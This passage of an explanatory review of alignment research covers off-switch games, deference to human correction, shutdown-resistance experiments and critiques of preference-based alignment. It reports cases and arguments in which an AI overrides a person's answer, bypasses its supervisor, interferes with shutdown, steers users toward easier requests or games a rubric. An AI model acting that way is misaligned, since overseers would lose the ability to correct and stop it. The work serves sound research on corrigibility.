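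Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this trade-off over many rounds in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In each round, a person gives a robot an order. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then either obeys or does what it thinks the person would prefer. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Over time it does better, unless the person gives perfect orders. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. An error-prone person has more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the gain takes longer to appear because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

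The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the true model, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model too many features rather than too few.

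They also propose a test for missing features, in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to take the ordered action. A robot with the right features can nearly always explain a single order this way. If it often can't, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Carey objects that a system protected against some kinds of modelling error is still incorrigible when it meets the others.

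A designer might instead make the system more uncertain than the evidence justifies. If the true chance that the action is good is 90 per cent but the system believes it is 60 per cent, it will defer to the person who errs 30 per cent of the time, which lowers the expected value by 1.3. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, systems produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Strengthening the incentive to defer reduced that value more when the system had more actions to choose from, so human oversight may be harder to preserve in complicated tasks.

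### When the system knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes the person knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a system helping a perfectly rational person may do better by not deferring.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code and knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

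| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the person agrees. Across both versions, the person and the assistant earn an average of 1.

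The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the person knows that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0, so modern code earns 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

Always deferring is optimal if the person has all the relevant information the assistant has, or if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed. Smaller improvements in the person's information or in communication can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the person can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask every time. If the person sees the full number, the assistant does best to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff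 rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which letting the assistant send one more message makes it defer less.

Because the best pair of policies earns the highest payoff by definition, the person benefits from all this provided the payoff captures everything they care about. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not. They also say it is unclear how often their examples would arise naturally. Their game keeps several idealisations of the original game, including a single round and no penalty for asking questions. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result depends on there being no such penalty. In the 90 per cent example, even with a person who made no mistakes, the system would act on its own if the penalty were more than 2.

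### The decision theory behind the result

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the game's assumptions about how a system reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that deferring is like gathering free information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967 can never make a decision worse on average. Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

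A designer may not want to make the first assumption. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and a system that follows one may refuse free information because it could be misleading. In the earlier example, if there were any chance that the person would wrongly allow the bad action, a system that judged each option only by its worst result would switch itself off instead of asking.

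The second assumption is hard to meet because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems would have to approximate it. A system that assigns any probability to updating incorrectly can have good reason to reject free information.

Even a system that satisfies both assumptions may not defer if the person's answer could be wrong. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

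If Alice's answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time and she says no, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. The booking is then worth 2.8 on average, so Rob would hear her answer and book anyway. By Good's theorem, hearing the answer can't hurt, but this doesn't imply that Rob should obey it.

Ignoring a doubtful answer is sensible if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right goal, and the right starting beliefs may be just as hard to write down.

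### Evidence from trained systems

"The Off-Switch Game" proves that uncertainty about a goal can make a system accept correction without a separate rule requiring it. The proof assumes that the person rarely errs and knows what the system knows, that asking the person carries no penalty, and that the system has sound beliefs and maximises expected utility. Neth remarks that nothing in the transformer architecture of language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether uncertainty makes a trained model easier to stop.

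Several experiments have tested how models respond to shutdown, but not to find out whether uncertainty about a goal makes them accept it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes two. In 2023, Perez and colleagues found that models with more RLHF training more often favoured avoiding shutdown in their questionnaire answers. In 2026, Schlatter and colleagues found that some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The paper also reports its own attempt to steer a small model's answers towards accepting shutdown, and cautions that an answer against shutdown doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation.

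*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is closer to the game, trains small networks to play a "child" that can switch off the "mother" supervising it. At one setting of the child's own reward, all five networks in each condition labelled "STOP" often switched the mother off, while those in the correction conditions almost never did. The paper attributes the switching-off to the size of the reward for care relative to the child's own reward, not to uncertainty about the goal.

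*The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. If a system trained this way deferred, its behavior would show that the rewards had worked, but would provide little evidence about whether uncertainty about its goal makes a system defer.

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical systems with different degrees of uncertainty about their goal, let each one disable its off switch, and vary how often the supervisor errs. In the worked example, the game predicts that the more certain systems will start to bypass the supervisor at an error rate of about 18 per cent, while the less certain ones will keep deferring up to about 43 per cent and then switch themselves off. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, tracked its uncertainty and learned from corrections, but its study measured how helpful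 it was, not whether it would let people switch it off.

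## Whether preferences are the right thing to specify

The off-switch game leaves a system unsure of what a person prefers, but it assumes that satisfying the person's preferences is the right goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this outlook preferentism and argue against it. They divide it into four claims:

- People's behaviour is roughly the maximisation of a utility function.
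- Rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

### The case for preferences

Stuart Russell gives the best-known defence of specifying preferences, based on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. He argues that people can't necessarily articulate their values, so designers should build machines that respond to those values "whatever they are". Such a machine could help one person train for a marathon and another write a novel without judging which life is better. A designer who built a theory of the good life into the machine would impose it on everyone who disagreed.

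The principles also keep the specification short. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell compares them with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which include a rule that a robot must protect itself. Russell considers that rule unnecessary because, if people want a machine to keep working, their preferences already give it a reason to avoid damage.

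Preferences are easier to measure than most alternatives. A person can compare two responses in a minute or so, and a developer can test a fitted model on comparisons left out of its training data. Claims about what is good for somebody are much harder to check.

Preferentists can allow for people's mistakes. Suppose someone asks for the shortest walk home without knowing that a bridge on the way is closed. A system that serves informed preferences would give them the route they would choose if they knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that designers could extend this approach to what people would want after more thought.

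### One request, six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with. Suppose a student tells an assistant, "Wake me at five every morning until my thesis is finished." The student shares a flat with a nurse who works nights.

| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Sounds the alarm at five every day, even if the student went to bed at four |
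| Expressed intentions | Sounds it at five, but skips the morning after a very late night |
| Revealed preferences | Lets the student sleep until eight, because they have switched off every earlier alarm |
| Informed preferences | Suggests writing in the evening, because the student writes more then and would choose it if they saw the figures |
| Interests | Protects the student's sleep, even if the thesis is late |
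| Values | Wakes the student with a vibrating wristband, so as not to wake the nurse |

Gabriel finds problems with revealed preferences that more data wouldn't fix. People choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and learn to expect little if they have always had little. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies, where the right response may matter most.

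Informed preferences correct errors of fact and reasoning, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody. A system that follows a person's interests, meaning what is good for them, is less likely to help them harm themselves. Gabriel also thinks people disagree less about interests than about what it is rational to want. Most accept that health, security and friendship are good for a person. But stealing can be in someone's interest, so we can't decide what a system may do for a person from their interests alone.

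Gabriel favours principles, which can combine the other targets. For example, an assistant could follow the student's intentions unless doing so would harm someone else. He admits that this leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. A preferentist can object that the assistant's designer gains power over the student, because the student can check whether the alarm went off at five but has no comparable way to check a claim about their interests.

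### Reasons and values that don't share a scale

A preference records which option someone considers better, but not why. Two readers might both prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, wrong one, one because she cares about accuracy and the other because he cares about brevity. They would disagree if the choice were between a long, accurate answer and a short, wrong one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system has to learn the reasons behind preferences to predict what people would endorse in new situations.

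Collecting the missing comparison works here because we already know the two candidate reasons. But the number of possible comparisons is infinite, as Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment*. To find out whether somebody values integrity, a designer has to ask about cases such as keeping a promise under pressure, and choosing those cases requires knowing what integrity is.

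Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the usual reward function, which adds up a reward for each step, can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Handing over £10 means something different if you promised to do it, and a reward that depends only on the current situation can't reflect this unless the situation includes a record of the promise. The objection is weaker for language models, because their reward models normally read the whole conversation. A utility function over whole histories avoids the problem, but is flexible enough to fit any behaviour.

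Their argument about incomparable values is harder to answer. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 for staying should make them prefer to stay. If they still can't choose, their preferences can't be represented by giving each option a single number. Staying and leaving would need equal numbers because the person prefers neither. But staying with £100 is better than staying without it, so it would need a higher number than leaving, even though the person doesn't prefer it to leaving.

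Two numbers for each option can represent this.

| Option | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 2 |
| Stay, with £100 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Leave | 2 | 8 |

Suppose one option counts as better than another only when it is ahead on one value and not behind on the other. Then the £100 makes staying better than it was, but staying still ranks neither above, below nor equal to leaving. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, experiments have found such gaps in people's preferences.

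A preferentist can reply that both the person and the system eventually have to act. This answer is good enough for many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score suits shopping, travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. But an assistant asked about emigration can set out the considerations and leave the decision to the person. A system built to find the highest-scoring option has less reason to do this. A designer who takes gaps in people's preferences seriously should at least let annotators mark two responses as impossible to compare, rather than equally good, because forced choices record a gap as a slight preference or as noise.

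### Whether a rational agent needs a utility function

The standard argument that a rational agent must be able to rank any two options is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but can't rank B against either. It may swap A for B, since it doesn't consider B worse, and then swap B for A− for the same reason. Each trade seemed acceptable, but the agent has ended up with A−, which it likes less than A.

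Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on an answer from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps B.

This agent now behaves as if it valued B at least as highly as A, so some utility function describes its choices. But nothing fixed that function in advance, and the agent could equally have kept A. A utility function can describe even a machine that does nothing, so knowing that one exists does little to help predict what an AI system will do. The money pump therefore doesn't show that designers must build systems with a complete ranking of outcomes.

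There may be a safety reason not to give an assistant the goal of maximizing its total reward over all requests. Suppose it receives a reward of 9 for an easy request and 6 for a hard one. If talking the user into the easier request reduces the reward by 1, the assistant still gains 2. Shutdown is the extreme case. It replaces the present request with one that never earns any reward, so the assistant has an incentive to avoid it.

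Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt a proposal by Thornley to remove this incentive. The system ranks two ways of behaving only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both cases. It has no preference between histories with different requests, so it never compares the 9 with the 6.

This idea is promising, but the team says it is unclear how to train such preferences at scale. The gap in preferences gives the system no reliable reason to steer the user, but no reason to avoid it either, so a designer would probably still want a rule against manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the goal, as in assistance games, might remove the bad incentives without incomplete preferences.

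### Preferences or the standards of a role

Even a consistent set of preferences can be a bad guide to what a system should do. Expected utility theory covers how an agent should pursue its ends but has no test for whether they are acceptable, so it treats a wish to learn Spanish and a wish to stalk a neighbour alike. Preferences also change, and the system itself may change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

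Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have systems meet the standards of their social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should:

- admit that it is unsure what the person wants
- leave hard choices to the person
- respect the person's deeper values, even over an immediate request
- refuse to harm others.

They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators usually say which response is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like to receive. Someone who never cooks can still judge which of two knives is the better kitchen knife. On this reading, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, so developers are wrong to describe the result as alignment with anyone's preferences.

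A preferentist might answer that the standards of a role come from what people want from it. The two views are then closer than they sound, but they can still lead to different training. If a user enjoys flattery, preference matching treats that as a reason to flatter them unless the designer corrects for it, whereas the standard of a good assistant can rule flattery out from the start. The danger of such a standard is that the assistant could use people's "deeper values" as an excuse to override them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the standard for society to decide.

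### Adding up preferences or agreeing on rules

The main theoretical argument for preferentism in systems that affect many people is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that every person's preferences, and the system's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Under these assumptions, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

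An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose a system maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. It can give two people a utility of 0.4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both people would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The system gives them 0.4 each instead, because the toss always leaves someone with 0. This overrules a unanimous choice, though we might defend it as fair.

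Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person who is equally likely to turn out to be anyone, but this requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which can't be done from pairwise choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people with incomplete preferences don't meet the theorem's conditions. They also argue that nobody could compute the best policy for all of humanity, and that no company or government able to build a system for this purpose has an incentive to make it impartial.

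A contractualist alternative is for systems to follow rules that the people affected could agree to. Suppose 1,000 users would each gain 1 unit from a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and ten authors would each lose 50. The net gain is 500, so adding up preferences favours the model. Under an agreement that gives copyright holders a veto, the authors could block it.

Vetoes can be harmful too, since one person could block a medical system that would help thousands. Contractualists usually reply that only reasonable objections count. But deciding whether an objection is reasonable would often require comparing how much each side stands to lose, and the approach was meant to avoid such comparisons.

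People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people could then use separate systems, provided these don't harm others, or that a system could follow the rules people would have agreed to. Predicting those rules requires evidence of what each person would accept, and much of it would come from their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this use of preferences, which they regard as information about people's values but not as what a system should aim to satisfy.

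### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want designers to record values in a more structured form than a ranking. They argue that a choice can reflect a lasting value, an addiction, social pressure or a passing fashion, and that a preference ordering records them all in the same way. Economists have tried to "launder" preferences by removing those that come from bias or addiction. Edelman and colleagues object that deciding what to remove requires a judgement about what is good for people, which the preferences don't contain. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that idealised preferences are neutral.

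Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed.

1. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. Someone who began by wanting the chatbot to cite the Bible might settle on whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience.
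3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation.
4. An algorithm combines the judgements into a graph and finds the values that come out as wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people would accept the method, but it doesn't show that a model trained on the winning values would behave better, because the method doesn't include training.

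The third step is also a pairwise comparison. Participants judge which of two values is wiser, rather than which of two responses they like more, but their judgements could still form a cycle or let a majority exclude a minority, so the designer still needs a rule for pooling them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that richer models of value remain mostly theoretical, with few working systems.

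In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how 94 papers on value alignment use the word "value". They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent didn't say which group of people held the values. Only 29 papers gave the number of annotators.

These figures probably overstate how far preferences dominate the field. The team drew its sample from papers that cite at least one of four influential works, and at least three of those works are about training on human feedback. Some of the readers' judgements were also unreliable. The paper reports average agreement of about 85 per cent, but the rates it lists for 15 questions average only 70 per cent. The readers agreed just 53 per cent of the time on whether a paper described values in a "thick" way, tied to a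 social setting, or a "thin" one, so it is hard to rely on the finding that only 3 per cent of the papers gave thick descriptions.

The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Developers who follow Smart and colleagues would say what they mean by a value, whose values they are using and how many people they asked. They would also read the prompts and responses in their preference data, since the team says many datasets consist largely of nonsensical conversations.

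### Written principles

Developers already use a simpler alternative: writing down how the system should behave. Edelman and colleagues give Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own responses using written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome such methods because they make the standard explicit.

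Edelman and colleagues, whose lead authors also include Zhi-Xuan, are more critical. They imagine a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to "be helpful" might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems, and all three would fit the instruction. If the developer adds "be safe" after some other failure, the model may start refusing every medical question. One principle that members of the public helped write, "The AI should be fun", gives even less guidance.

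These are good objections to short slogans, but they apply less to a document that ranks its principles, explains their purpose and works through difficult cases. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. Even a clear document is not enough on its own. OpenAI's document discouraged sycophancy, but the company still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

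A developer who uses the principles still needs preference judgements. Somebody has to choose which principles to include and, to settle the exam case, compare the three responses and judge which is best. Smart and colleagues found that researchers often ask a language model to make such comparisons instead of a person. The developer can then train on far more comparisons, but still needs people to check whether the model applies the principles as intended.

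### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric turns general principles into criteria for a particular task. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the developer uses the total as the reward. For a question about a painkiller, the criteria might be a correct dose, a warning about other medicines, and plain language. Response A might give the right dose and the warning but be full of jargon, while response B might give the right dose in plain words but leave out the warning.

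| Weights for dose, warning and plain language | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 5, 2, 3 | 7 | 8 |

A small change in the rubric's weights reverses the result. One way to choose the weights is to show doctors pairs of responses, ask which one a patient should receive, and fit the weights to their answers. The rubric is then a linear reward model with named features, and it has the same problems as other linear reward models, such as the risk of contradicting a unanimous preference.

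Adding up the marks also assumes that plain language can make up for a missing warning. If the doctors think nothing can, the developer should make the warning a requirement and use the weights only to rank the responses that include it.

Rubrics have an advantage over an ordinary reward model because they show why a response got its score. A developer can see that response B lost marks for the missing warning and check whether the scoring model was right. But a policy can still learn to score higher without giving better answers, as it did in the *Rubric Dropout* experiment on medical questions.

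A developer can test whether a rubric or a set of principles is working by showing people pairs of responses and asking which one they would rather receive and, separately, which one better meets the written standard. If the answers nearly always match, it makes little difference whether the developer trains the system on preferences or on the standard. If they differ, as they might for students who want the exam answers, the developer has to choose between the two, and collecting more answers won't settle that choice.
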